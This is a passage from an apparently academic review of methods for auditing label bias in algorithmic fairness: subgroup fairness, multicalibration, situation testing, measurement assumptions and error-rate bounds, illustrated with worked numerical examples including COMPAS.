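A stronger reply is to keep comparing groups but use many more of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but it rejects every black woman and every white man. Model 3 does something similar with college and group membership.

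Kearns and colleagues require fairness across a large collection of subgroups, such as every combination of the protected attributes. For demographic parity, each subgroup must satisfy

(subgroup's share of the population) × |overall acceptance rate − subgroup's acceptance rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a small limit that the auditor chooses. Group B as a whole scores 0.5 × 0 = 0. Group B's North graduates make up a tenth of all applicants, and model 3 accepts none of them, so they score 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Its South graduates score the same. With γ at 0.02, the auditor would find both subgroups, provided that she included college among the attributes.

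Multiplying by size partly solves the problem that finely divided groups become too small to measure. A subgroup of two people can hardly affect the result, so the auditor doesn't need to know its acceptance rate precisely. Kearns and colleagues note that the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, although the number of subgroups doubles with each added attribute. But multiplying by size also means that a single token applicant is far too small a subgroup to count.

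Kearns and colleagues prove that searching so many subgroups is as hard as "agnostic learning", the task of finding the best rule of a given type when no rule fits perfectly. No fast method is likely to work in every case, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well in practice. The auditor trains a second program to predict the first one's decisions from people's protected attributes. If it succeeds, its predictions point to a subgroup that the first program treats unusually. Kearns and colleagues used this approach on a data set about crime in US communities to train classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across all the subgroups that a weighted sum of 18 attributes can define.

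Methods for subgroup fairness don't try to protect every possible subgroup. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies, and an auditor can identify that set only after seeing the mistakes. It is reasonable not to expect a classifier to be fair to that set, but an auditor of labels needs to find exactly the people whose labels are wrong.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) takes a similar approach to calibration. Under ordinary calibration, a lender can give every member of a group the group's average score, say 0.5, and the scores are perfectly calibrated even though they do not distinguish qualified members from the rest. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every sufficiently large subgroup that a given type of calculation can pick out, such as any subgroup defined by a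 combination of four attributes. If such a calculation can identify the qualified members of a group, their scores must be accurate too.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe multicalibration as a compromise between calibration for whole groups and an accurate probability for each person. They also prove that, given a set of models, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose average squared error is at most slightly higher than that of the best model in the set.

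Both methods are more sensitive than comparing two large groups, but the versions that use labels inherit the labels' errors. Model 3 matches every recorded label, so it has zero recorded errors and is calibrated in every subgroup, however finely the groups are divided. Kearns and colleagues assume that their auditor sees each person's true label. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues write that their method deals with bias introduced during learning, and that unfair data is the most important problem it doesn't address.

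Now suppose that the files don't record anyone's college but contain enough information to tell who is qualified. In group B, 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones have a positive label. In group A, the figures are 100% and 0%. A predictor that is multicalibrated on the recorded labels must give these four sets of people average scores of 0.8, 0.2, 1 and 0. If the firm accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, it corrects all 200 errors. But if it has only 500 places and gives them to the highest scorers, they all go to group A.

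Demographic parity across subgroups avoids this problem because it doesn't use labels. It flags the North and South graduates in group B, but it would also flag a college whose graduates really were weaker. The auditor can look into this by comparing people from the same college. Half of group A's North graduates have a positive label, while none of group B's do.

### Situation testing

Situation testing makes this kind of comparison for each person separately. The name comes from a legal method in which testers who are alike except for a protected attribute apply for the same job or flat. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini adapted it in 2011 to search existing records. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) explain and extend the procedure in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*. They say it can be run on a model's decisions or on training data, so an auditor can apply it directly to recorded labels.

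That makes it more useful here than the attribute-flip test, since nobody can make a manager repeat last year's decisions on altered files. Situation testing looks for real people who resemble the person in question:

1. Choose a member of the protected group.
2. Measure how far this person is from everyone else. For a number such as salary, the distance is the difference divided by the range in the data. For a category such as occupation, it is 0 if the two people match and 1 if they don't. The overall distance is the average over all attributes except the protected one.
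3. Find the k nearest people inside the protected group and the k nearest outside it.
4. Subtract the share of negative decisions among the outside neighbours from the share among the inside neighbours. Call the result Δp.
5. Check whether Δp is larger than chance would explain.

If p₁ is the share of negative decisions among the inside neighbours and p₂ the share among the outside neighbours, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

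Δp − 1.645 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / k}

Suppose a bank rejects a woman, and k is 15. If it also rejected nine of the 15 most similar women and three of the 15 most similar men, Δp is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The lower end of the interval is 0.13, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If it rejected only six of the women, Δp is 0.2 and the lower end is −0.07, so the difference could be due to chance.

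The formula can make an auditor too confident. When the bank rejects all 15 women and accepts all 15 men, the interval shrinks to a single point, showing no uncertainty despite a sample of only 30 people. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention exact methods for small samples. Each interval also covers only one person's case, so an auditor who tested 1,712 women at this level could expect up to about 86 false alarms even if the bank had treated everyone alike.

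Suppose the files in the swapped example record each applicant's college and enough other information to place people of similar ability near one another. For a qualified North graduate in group B, all 15 inside neighbours have negative labels and all 15 outside neighbours have positive ones, so Δp is 1. For an unqualified South graduate in group B, Δp is −1, which indicates favourable treatment. Δp is 0 for everyone else in the group, so the test identifies exactly the 200 people with wrong labels. It would also find the 200 people in the original example if group A had similar applicants from the same district.

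Without the college, Δp is about 0.2 for all 500 qualified members of group B and about −0.2 for all 500 unqualified ones. The auditor learns that the labels understate some people and overstate others, but not which people.

When k is large enough, the neighbours include everyone in each group, and Alvarez and Ruggieri note that Δp then equals the ordinary difference in demographic parity, which is 0 in this example. So the choice of k determines how far the test compares individuals rather than groups. Binns argues more generally that individual fairness is a special case of group fairness, because it still generalises about people who share the same features. Situation testing fits this description, but it gives each person their own comparison group, and the auditor doesn't need to guess in advance that North College matters.

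The test can find only errors that differ between the groups. If the manager had rejected every North graduate in group A as well, Δp would be 0 for all of them. A large Δp doesn't prove an error, since the neighbours may differ in some way the files don't show. Alvarez and Ruggieri call the cases the test finds "potential" discrimination, which someone would still have to argue in court.

### Causal versions

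Some of the features used to find neighbours may themselves reflect unequal treatment. If women earn less because employers discouraged them from well-paid careers, comparing a woman with men on the same salary ignores that disadvantage. *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (2016) uses a causal network, a diagram of which attributes influence which, to help find similar records. Alvarez and Ruggieri go further. They use a causal model, as counterfactual fairness does, to generate the record a woman would hypothetically have as a man, and then look for the men closest to that record. They still compare her with the women closest to her actual record.

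They first tried this on simulated loan applications. The bank adds an applicant's salary to five times their account balance, and lends if the total exceeds $225,000. The simulation lowers a woman's salary by $15,000 on average and her balance by $5,700. A man with a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $30,000 has a total of $250,000 and gets the loan. A woman who would otherwise have had the same figures has $85,000 and $24,300, so her total is $206,500 and the bank rejects her. The bank also rejects men with her salary and balance, so ordinary situation testing detects no discrimination.

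With k = 15, the ordinary test flagged 55 of the 1,712 women and the causal version flagged 288, including all 55. For the women whom only the causal version flagged, the bank had rejected 92% of their inside neighbours and 99% of the men with similar records, but only 5% of the men who resembled the women's hypothetical records.

There is reason to doubt the 55 cases from the ordinary test. The bank's rule doesn't use gender, so a man and a woman with the same salary and balance always get the same decision, and a perfect comparison would have found no cases. But the neighbours weren't exact matches. The women's inside neighbours had an average total of about $224,800, just under the bank's cutoff, while the outside neighbours averaged about $227,900. The number of cases rose to 204 with k = 250, which brings in less similar people. An auditor can reduce this problem by setting a maximum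 distance for neighbours, as Alvarez and Ruggieri describe.

Another experiment used the records of 21,790 real law school applicants but applied the researchers' own admission rule, based on grades and test scores. The results therefore show how the methods behave, not whether any law school discriminated. With k = 15, the ordinary test flagged 33 non-white applicants and the causal version flagged 256. Among women, they flagged 77 and 78 respectively.

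When Alvarez and Ruggieri ran the causal version separately for race and for gender, only eight non-white women showed a disadvantage on both, but 130 showed one when they treated "non-white woman" as a single attribute. So comparing individuals doesn't remove the problem that Kearns and colleagues identified, because the auditor still has to decide which groups the inside and outside neighbours come from.

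The causal version also depends on a model that nobody can fully check. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe theirs as an agreed view of the problem, not necessarily the correct one, and they assume it leaves out no hidden common causes. Even with a correct model, a flagged case may have a correct label. In the loan simulation, 233 women were flagged only by the causal version. The bank may have judged many of them correctly if the label is meant to record whether someone can repay from their present income, but most of their labels are wrong if it is meant to record what they would have earned without the disadvantage.

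## The view that assumptions about measurement come first

In the loan simulation, the same label could be right or wrong depending on what the bank wanted it to record. Some researchers conclude that the choice between comparing groups and comparing individuals is secondary, because neither comparison can reveal label bias without an assumption about how the records relate to the facts. An auditor might find a gap between two groups, or different labels for two people who appear similar. Either finding is evidence of an error only if she also believes that the groups, or the two people, are alike in reality.

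### Three spaces

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) gives the best-known version of this view. It describes a decision about people using three "spaces", each a set of points with a distance between every two. The construct space contains the qualities on which an organisation would ideally base its decision, and its distances are how much people truly differ for the purposes of the task. Nobody can observe this space directly. The observed space contains what the organisation can measure, and the decision space contains the outcomes. In the paper's example, a college wants to admit applicants with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but it has only their answers to a questionnaire about grit.

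Distances between people can change from one space to the next. Friedler and colleagues call the size of this change "distortion". If f takes people from space X to space Y, its distortion is the smallest number ρ for which

| d_X(p, q) − d_Y(f(p), f(q)) | ≤ ρ

for every pair of people p and q. If two applicants differ by 0.1 in grit but by 0.4 in their questionnaire scores, the distortion is at least 0.3. A single badly measured pair is enough to make it large.

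Friedler and colleagues mostly discuss features, but their scheme also applies to labels. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, put the true label in the construct space, the recorded label in the observed space, and the prediction in the decision space.

Since the construct space is hidden, any guarantee about it needs an assumption. Friedler and colleagues name two such assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the distortion between the construct space and the observed space is very small, perhaps 0.01. For labels, Yeom and Tschantz simplify this to the claim that every recorded label is correct. The second, "we're all equal", is that all groups look nearly the same in the construct space, however different they look in the records. For labels, this means the groups have equal true base rates.

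### What each assumption guarantees

If "what you see is what you get" holds, an organisation can guarantee similar decisions for truly similar people by using a rule that roughly preserves the distances between people in the records. The proof is simple addition. Suppose two applicants truly differ by 0.05, measurement changes any distance by at most 0.02, and the decision rule changes it by at most another 0.03. Their chances of acceptance then differ by at most 0.10.

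The guarantee fails without the assumption. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college entrance test, work differently for African-American students. Suppose two equally able applicants end up 0.4 apart in the records for this kind of reason. A rule that uses only the records can't distinguish them from two applicants who really are 0.4 apart. To be sure of treating the equal pair alike, it would have to treat every pair at that recorded distance alike, including pairs who really differ. Friedler and colleagues conclude that no rule can guarantee individual fairness under "structural bias", where the records distort distances between groups more than distances within them.

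They also prove a narrower impossibility result that doesn't depend on measurement errors. As with the Dwork condition, the cutoff of a yes-or-no rule will separate some nearly identical people if there are applicants all along the range.

For groups, the guarantee relies on the assumption that "we're all equal". If the groups are nearly the same in reality and a rule gives them nearly the same outcomes, the whole process has added little difference between them. Friedler and colleagues call this non-discrimination. It holds however large the gap between the groups is in the records, because a rule that satisfies demographic parity removes that gap from the outcomes.

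Both approaches can fail when the groups differ and the records exaggerate the difference. Suppose that 50% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, but the records show only 30% for group B. A rule that follows the records produces a 20-point gap in acceptance rates, twice the true gap. Demographic parity produces no gap, so group A does worse than its qualifications warrant. Friedler and colleagues use a similar case to argue that a designer must choose an assumption before choosing a method.

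### Two readings of the 20-point gap

In the original worked example, the recorded base rates are 50% and 30%. The auditor can read these figures in two ways:

| | What you see is what you get | We're all equal, and group A's labels are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified in group B | 300 | 500 |
| Wrong labels in group B | None | At least 200 |
| Model 1 | Makes no mistakes | Rejects at least 200 qualified people |
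| Model 2 | Accepts 200 unqualified people | May make no mistakes |

Every entry in her files is the same under both readings. Assuming that "we're all equal" also doesn't determine which group has the wrong labels. The shared base rate could be 50%, with 200 qualified members of group B labeled unqualified, or 30%, with 200 unqualified members of group A labeled qualified. It could also be anywhere in between, but at least 200 labels are wrong in every case.

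The records can sometimes rule out a combination of assumptions. Favier and colleagues' test showed that equal base rates and evenly spread flips can't both hold here, but it couldn't rule out equal base rates alone.

*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two assumptions contradict each other when the recorded rates differ between groups. When the rates match, an auditor can hold both. In the swapped example, where the manager judged applicants by their college, both recorded rates are 50%, so an auditor who believes that the groups are equal has no reason to doubt the labels, although 200 of them are wrong.

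The same ambiguity affects changes over time. If fewer women at a clinic receive a particular diagnosis this year, the disease may have become rarer, or doctors may be missing more cases. In *Label Bias, Label Shift*, Brown and Dai (2020) discuss both possibilities and observe that most work on label bias assumes equal true base rates, so any gap in the labels counts as bias.

### One belief, two definitions

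Friedler and colleagues' results seem to tie individual fairness to one assumption and group fairness to the other. Binns argues that this tie is not necessary. He thinks the real disagreement is about why groups differ in the records, and that people can build either explanation into either kind of definition.

In his college admissions case, the staff conclude that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. They can account for this in a similarity metric by treating a score of 1500 in that group as similar to a score of 1600 in the other. If they believe adversity explains the whole difference between the groups, they can instead require equal acceptance rates. If they believe the difference comes from applicants' own choices, they can compare raw scores or require calibration, which allows unequal acceptance rates.

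| Belief about the gap | Comparing individuals | Comparing groups |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices explain it | Use raw scores in the metric | Require calibration |
| Unjust conditions explain it | Adjust scores by group in the metric | Require demographic parity |

Suppose adversity lowers every score in one group by exactly 100 points, and the two groups' scores would otherwise have the same distribution. Cutoffs of 1500 for that group and 1600 for the other then satisfy both the adjusted metric and demographic parity. An applicant from the other group who scored 1550 may complain that the college admitted someone with 1500. On Binns's account, this applicant is really disputing the 100-point adjustment, whether the college used a group or an individual definition of fairness.

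Binns also argues that the two kinds of definition can serve the same moral aims, such as treating like cases alike and not penalising people for circumstances beyond their control. A metric can serve both aims, for example by giving extra credit to an applicant who took the exam in a second language.

It is less clear which assumption equal error rates go with. Binns suggests that they may suit someone who suspects structural discrimination. Yeom and Tschantz instead match equalised odds with "what you see is what you get". They define "disparity amplification" as a larger gap in predictions than in true labels, and prove that equalised odds prevents it if the recorded labels are correct, but may not if they are wrong. Model 1, for example, satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels yet has a 20-point gap between equally qualified groups. An auditor who suspects the labels should therefore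 follow Yeom and Tschantz and not rely on equalised odds, unless she can measure error rates against the true labels.

### Similarity and merit are measurements too

An adjusted metric requires someone to decide what counts as similar. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) approach this problem in *Measurement and Fairness* with methods from the social sciences, where researchers distinguish a construct, such as socio-economic status, from the procedure they use to measure it.

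Even measuring height requires assumptions. Errors in repeated ruler readings tend to average out, but errors in the heights people report on dating sites don't. Research has found that men overstate their height more often than women, and by more. Someone who took the reported heights at face value would overestimate the height difference between the sexes.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that similarity is harder still because it is "essentially contested", meaning that people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. They say the same of an applicant's quality, or merit. A better test can reduce errors in measuring an agreed quality, but it can't settle which quality matters. They criticise Dwork and colleagues for relying on a metric "as agreed upon by society", because this phrase obscures how hard it is to state and test the assumptions behind such a metric. They also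 criticise work that assumes true quality can be accurately inferred from a person's features.

Whether a label is wrong depends on what it is meant to record. Suppose two admissions officers agree that adversity has left an applicant less prepared than her classmates, but that she could catch up within a year. A negative label may be correct if "qualified" means ready to start now, but wrong if it means likely to graduate. More data about the applicant won't settle whether the label is wrong until the officers agree on what it should record.

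Jacobs and Wallach disagree with Binns about the two families of definition. They call individual and group fairness conflicting ideas of fairness, which differ over how much one person's experience should matter. When Friedler and her co-authors returned to their framework in 2021, they similarly wrote in *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* that the two notions reflect fundamentally different goals. Reverse tokenism supports this view. A bank that rejects one outstanding applicant has wronged that person whatever anyone believes about the groups, but the rejection barely changes the group averages. Binns can still be right that both kinds of definition can serve the same moral aims, because his argument doesn't require them to detect the same errors.

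### Between the extremes

The two assumptions are also unrealistic. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of methods for ordering people or items, describes them as "two extreme cases", and Yeom and Tschantz think that neither is likely to hold in practice. They propose a number α, between 0 and 1, for the share of the recorded gap that is real:

true gap = α × recorded gap

"We're all equal" corresponds to α = 0, and "what you see is what you get" implies α = 1. If α is 0.5, 10 points of the 20-point gap in the worked example are real. A model passes the test if the gap in its predictions is no larger than α times the recorded gap, which is 10 points here. Model 1 fails because its gap is 20 points, and model 2 passes.

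They also calculate the cost of choosing the wrong value. If the true value is α and the auditor enforces a smaller one, α′, the model's accuracy on the true labels, averaged over the two groups, can be at most

1 − ½(α − α′) × recorded gap

Suppose the whole 20-point gap is real. An auditor who enforces α′ = 0.5 limits accuracy to 95%, and one who enforces demographic parity limits it to 90%. An auditor who sets α′ too high may approve a model that widens the true gap. Yeom and Tschantz suggest using social research and public dialogue to set α.

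This range leaves out some possibilities. Binns mentions that a group with more positive records may have an even larger lead in reality, or may actually be behind. The formula for α uses only the size of each gap, so it doesn't show which group is ahead.

An auditor can also avoid choosing a single value. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a sensitivity analysis in which she sets the probability that a recorded label is wrong, then calculates the range of values a fairness measure could take. Model 1 has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups on the recorded labels. If 5% of the 2,000 labels are wrong, group B could have another 100 qualified people, and the model's true positive rate there could be as low as 300/400, or 75%. If 10% are wrong, it could be as low as 60%, which is the actual figure. She still has to defend her choice of 5% or 10%, but she can show how much her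 conclusion depends on it.

Some evidence suggests that the exact assumption doesn't always matter. Brown and Dai flipped labels in artificial data and in the Adult data, then tested five methods for making classifiers fairer. Most combinations of method and measure held up well under different patterns of error. In the exceptions, the kind of error mattered more than the amount. One method learned a very different rule when the disadvantaged group had positives marked as negative and the advantaged group also had negatives marked as positive. With another method, the same mixture of errors in the test labels could make a fair classifier look unfair. But Brown and Dai trained classifiers only on data with equal true base rates, so their results don't show what happens when the groups' true rates differ.

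### Equal in what respect?

Friedler and colleagues' axiom "We're all equal" can mean either that the groups have equal abilities, or that a decision-maker should treat them as equal because any differences arose from circumstances outside people's control. They use one axiom for both meanings because the mathematics is the same.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that this conflates equal potential at birth with equal abilities now. They distinguish "life's bias", which affects how people's potential develops into ability, from "measurement bias", which affects how records reflect that ability.

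They illustrate the difference with a lending example from Binns, in which women have worse repayment records than men. One possible reason is that bank clerks allowed men more time to pay. Another is that more women are single parents, which makes repayment harder. Demographic parity would flag the gap in both cases. If the label is meant to record how reliably people repay, only the clerks' leniency makes the records misleading. Records that reflect the strain on single parents can be correct even though that strain may be unjust.

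Hertweck and colleagues also argue that demographic parity isn't always justified, even when groups start with equal potential and later injustice makes them differ. They imagine a severe congenital disorder for which everyone has the same underlying risk. Pollution raises that risk, and discrimination has forced mothers from one group to live near polluting factories. A perfect prenatal test finds more cases in that group, so more of its members receive a treatment that cures the disorder but causes migraines. Every label is correct, even though the gap results from a serious injustice. Equalising the treatment rates would therefore require at least one wrong diagnosis, which would either deny someone the cure or give someone migraines for no benefit.

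In their other example, rescue drones would save the most lives by concentrating on a flooded city, but people in the suburbs would then have a much lower chance of rescue. They argue that it would be fairer to make the chances more equal, even if no injustice determined where people live. They admit that this case is less conclusive. The two examples weaken the claim that a belief about what caused a gap determines which definition to use.

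### Once the auditor has chosen an assumption

An assumption can be stated explicitly and still be false. Friedler and colleagues say that people may adopt one as a belief or as a strategic choice, and that the mathematics is the same either way. Either is reasonable for a college designing an admissions policy, but an auditor who wants to know whether 200 people have the wrong label is asking a factual question. She may need evidence from outside the labels, such as a later measure of how well those people performed.

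The definitions still differ after she chooses an assumption. Even if she knows that the groups are equally qualified and that group A's labels are correct, comparing base rates in the original example shows only that at least 200 of group B's labels are wrong, but not which ones. To identify the wrong labels, she needs a further assumption about which applicants are alike.

In the swapped example, the recorded gap is zero, so every value of α gives a true gap of zero, and model 3 passes Yeom and Tschantz's test. They also describe a more extreme case, in which a model is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other, yet accepts half of each. They intend their criterion to incriminate a model, not necessarily to clear it. A sound similarity metric would reveal the errors in both cases.

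An adjusted metric can also leave individual errors uncorrected if its designer knows only the average effect of bias. Suppose adversity lowered SAT scores by 200 points for half of a group and had no effect on the other half. Adding 100 points to everyone's score would correct the group's average but leave each member's score wrong by 100 points.

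## Can group comparisons be trusted when they are scored against biased labels?

Many auditors compute the standard group measures on the labels they have and check whether the groups match, without making any explicit assumption about measurement. The table shows these measures for the two models in the original worked example, first with the available labels and then with the true labels. Each cell lists the figure for group A, then group B. Precision is the share of accepted applicants who have a positive label.

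| | Accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, recorded labels | 50% / 30% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Model 1, true labels | 50% / 30% | 100% / 60% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Model 2, recorded labels | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 29% | 100% / 60% |
| Model 2, true labels | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

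Model 1 looks perfect on the recorded labels apart from its unequal acceptance rates, but it rejects 200 of group B's 500 qualified applicants. Model 2 is right about everyone, but 200 of group B's 700 recorded negatives count as false positives because it accepts them. An auditor who requires equalised odds will approve model 1 and reject model 2.

Equal opportunity still can't distinguish the two models on the recorded labels. Model 1 does better on predictive parity, which requires equal precision in each group. Predictive parity would not reveal the problem even with the true labels, because everyone model 1 accepts is qualified and the harm falls on people it rejects.

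### How a model treats the mislabelled people

The 200 mislabelled applicants account for every difference between the recorded and true figures. Let ν be the share of a group's true positives who have a negative label, and let h be the share of those mislabelled people whom the model accepts. If no other labels are wrong, then

true TPR = (1 − ν) × recorded TPR + ν × h

where TPR is the true positive rate. For model 1 in group B, ν is 0.4 and h is 0, which gives 60%. For model 2, h is 1, which gives 100%. The auditor can calculate the recorded TPR but can't see ν or h, so any claim that equal opportunity survives label bias depends on what she assumes about them.

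Liao and Naghizadeh assume that labelling errors fall at random on group B's qualified members, whatever their features. The mislabelled people then resemble the correctly labelled ones, and a model accepts both at the same rate. So h equals the recorded TPR, which is therefore correct. The recorded false positive rate is too high for a good model, because the recorded negatives include qualified people, whom such a model tends to accept.

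Suppose a group has 1,000 members, half of them qualified, and a model accepts 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified. Random errors in the labels change its measured performance as follows:

| Labels | Accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 45% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 40% of qualified people marked unqualified | 45% | 80% | 30% | 53% |
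| 40% of unqualified people marked qualified | 45% | 60% | 10% | 93% |

This explains why demographic parity remains reliable when labels miss positives in the disadvantaged group or include undeserved positives in the advantaged group. Equal opportunity also remains reliable in the first case, and equal false positive rates in the second. Equalised odds uses both error rates, so either kind of mistake can distort it. Precision changes in both cases.

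Liao and Naghizadeh's experiments mostly fit this pattern. On the FICO credit scores, the rule trained to equalise false positive rates left a gap in those rates of about 0.04 on the true labels when bias was high, compared with less than 0.01 when the data were unbiased. Equalised odds seemed to remain satisfied on FICO, but not on the other data sets. In the German credit data, equal opportunity was still satisfied when unqualified members of the advantaged group were wrongly labelled as qualified, although in theory it generally shouldn't be. Unqualified members of that group made up only 15% of the data, so there were few labels to flip.

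A rule can get worse while still satisfying a fairness criterion. On the FICO data, demographic parity held on the true labels, but the biased records raised its cutoffs faster than those under equal opportunity, and the lender lost more money. The guarantee also covers only errors in labels. If the records understate group B's test scores, a rule trained on those scores generally won't satisfy any of these criteria, including demographic parity, on the correct scores.

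*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* reaches a less hopeful result about equalised odds. If a model satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels, the paper proves that

gap in true TPR = |recorded TPR − recorded FPR| × difference in ν between the groups

where FPR is the false positive rate. For model 1 this gives 1 × 0.4, or exactly the 40 points in the first table. The formula implies that a model more accurate on the recorded labels will have a larger true gap.

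The proof assumes that a model treats mislabelled positives like everyone else with a negative label, so that h equals the recorded FPR. This holds for model 1, which copies the labels. But it is hard to reconcile with the paper's other assumption, that errors don't depend on people's features, because a model that uses only features would then treat mislabelled positives like other positives, as in Liao and Naghizadeh's analysis. The formula therefore suits errors that a model can learn from the features, such as those in the district in the worked example, while Liao and Naghizadeh's result suits random errors.

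### When enforcing parity does harm

Blum and Stangl showed that equal opportunity can repair one-sided label errors. When errors go in both directions, the same constraint can hurt the group whose labels are correct. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* gives an example with four types of applicant and a single rule for both groups. Group A has 100 people of each type, and only types 3 and 4 are qualified. Group B has 300 unqualified people of type 1 and 100 qualified people of each other type. Group A's labels are correct, but a quarter of the labels for each type in group B are wrong.

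Without a constraint, the rule that best fits the recorded labels accepts types 3 and 4. Under equal opportunity, the paper's best rule accepts types 2 and 4. Each cell again lists group A first, then group B.

| | Recorded true positive rate | Actual true positive rate | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% / 50% | 100% / 67% | 100% / 83% |
| Equal opportunity | 50% / 50% | 50% / 67% | 50% / 83% |

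The constraint closes the recorded gap by making the rule wrong about half of group A, and it does not improve either measure for group B. The paper's other example, in which 70% of one group's true negatives have a positive label, is less convincing because a single rule fitted to both groups would be wrong about half of group A even without a constraint.

The paper also proves a result about two groups that are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has labels with random errors in both directions. Suppose that half of each group is qualified and that 30% of the second group's labels are wrong. A model that accepts 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people has a recorded true positive rate of 90% in the first group. In the second group, 30% of the people labeled qualified are actually unqualified, so the recorded rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%, or 66%. If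 the model treats the two groups alike, it can close this gap only by accepting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless for identifying qualified people.

A test on the Adult data showed a milder version of this. The researchers flipped 30% of women's labels at random and left men's labels alone. Adding an equal opportunity constraint reduced accuracy from 80% to 73% for men and from 92% to 88% for women. The false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%. The theorem doesn't strictly apply because men and women in Adult are not identical groups, but the constraint still harmed men more than women, even though only women's labels had been changed.

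### Bounds on the true error rates

An auditor who doesn't know how a model treats the mislabelled people can calculate the best and worst cases. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. The recorded label is rearrest and the true label is reoffending. They call people who reoffend without being caught "hidden recidivists". They cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

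In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate (the share of reoffenders rated as low risk) for white defendants. A common reply is that these gaps merely reflect different rearrest rates, since Kleinberg and colleagues and others had proved that a calibrated tool generally can't equalise error rates when base rates differ. Fogliato and colleagues therefore asked whether the gaps would disappear if the two groups really reoffended equally often. For the reoffending rates to be equal, 12% of all white defendants would have to be hidden recidivists, meaning people who reoffended but were not rearrested.

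They assume, for simplicity, that nobody is falsely arrested and that the records for Black defendants are correct, though they admit both assumptions are implausible. The 12% can also represent how much more hidden reoffending there is among white defendants than among Black defendants.

To see how the calculation works, take 1,000 white defendants and suppose, for round numbers, that police rearrested 400. The recorded false positive rate for white defendants was 23% and the false negative rate was 48%, which gives these counts:

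| | Rated low risk | Rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 192 | 208 |
| Not rearrested | 462 | 138 |

Of the 600 people whom police didn't rearrest, 120 are hidden recidivists. The true number of reoffenders is therefore 520, and the true error rates depend on how COMPAS rated those 120 people:

| Hidden recidivists rated high risk | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
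|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 60% | 60% |
| 23% | 23% | 55% | 68% |
| 52% | 16% | 48% | 78% |
| All | 4% | 37% | 95% |

White defendants had the lower false positive rate, so that gap is smaller than it looks only if their true rate is above the recorded 23%, which requires COMPAS to have rated fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists as high risk. White defendants also had the higher false negative rate, so that gap is smaller than it looks only if COMPAS rated more than 52% of the hidden recidivists as high risk. Both conditions can't be true, and if the share is between 23% and 52%, both gaps are larger than they look. These thresholds come from the recorded error rates and don't depend on the round figure of 400.

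So equal rates of reoffending would not account for the disparities. Fogliato and colleagues think it unlikely that COMPAS rates undetected reoffenders as high risk more often than those whom police catch. If they are right, the true gap in false negative rates is at least as large as the recorded one.

Calibration is just as sensitive. COMPAS appeared calibrated by race when the researchers tested it on rearrests, but 20 hidden recidivists would be enough to make it fail if they all had a risk score of 8 out of 10. Counting hidden recidivists could also have the opposite effect. Fogliato and colleagues built a similar tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. The records showed 13,552 white reoffenders, and another 1,001 hidden ones, or 6.9% of the combined total, could make the tool look calibrated. The figures of 20 and 1,001 assume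 that the hidden recidivists are wherever they would change the result most, so they show what is possible given the records, not what is likely.

*The Fragility of Fairness* automates this kind of calculation, and its program reproduced the COMPAS bounds. The researchers then changed the assumptions. If errors in the labels don't depend on people's features, the true false negative rate must equal the recorded one, which is the 52% row of the table. This assumption narrows the range to a single figure without any new data. The researchers warn that unrealistic assumptions can give auditors a false sense of security, and they advise running the analysis with few assumptions first to see which later ones the result depends on.

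They also trained three kinds of classifier to satisfy various group criteria on 14 data sets, and calculated how large the true violations could be if the data were biased. Demographic parity was the most robust criterion and predictive parity the least. Equalised odds was less robust than either error rate alone, because they measured it by whichever rate had the larger gap. One classifier trained on the Adult data set to satisfy equalised odds could have the largest violation possible if up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing from the data.

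### Experiments with planted errors

Bounds include extreme cases that may never arise. Researchers can learn more about typical effects by planting errors in data and scoring the resulting models on the original labels. In the flipping experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, the gap in true positive rates usually grew with the share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels that they flipped. They repeated each experiment ten times. These are the average gaps for a selection of the data sets:

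| Data set | No flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Photographs of skin conditions, by skin tone | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| German credit, by age | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
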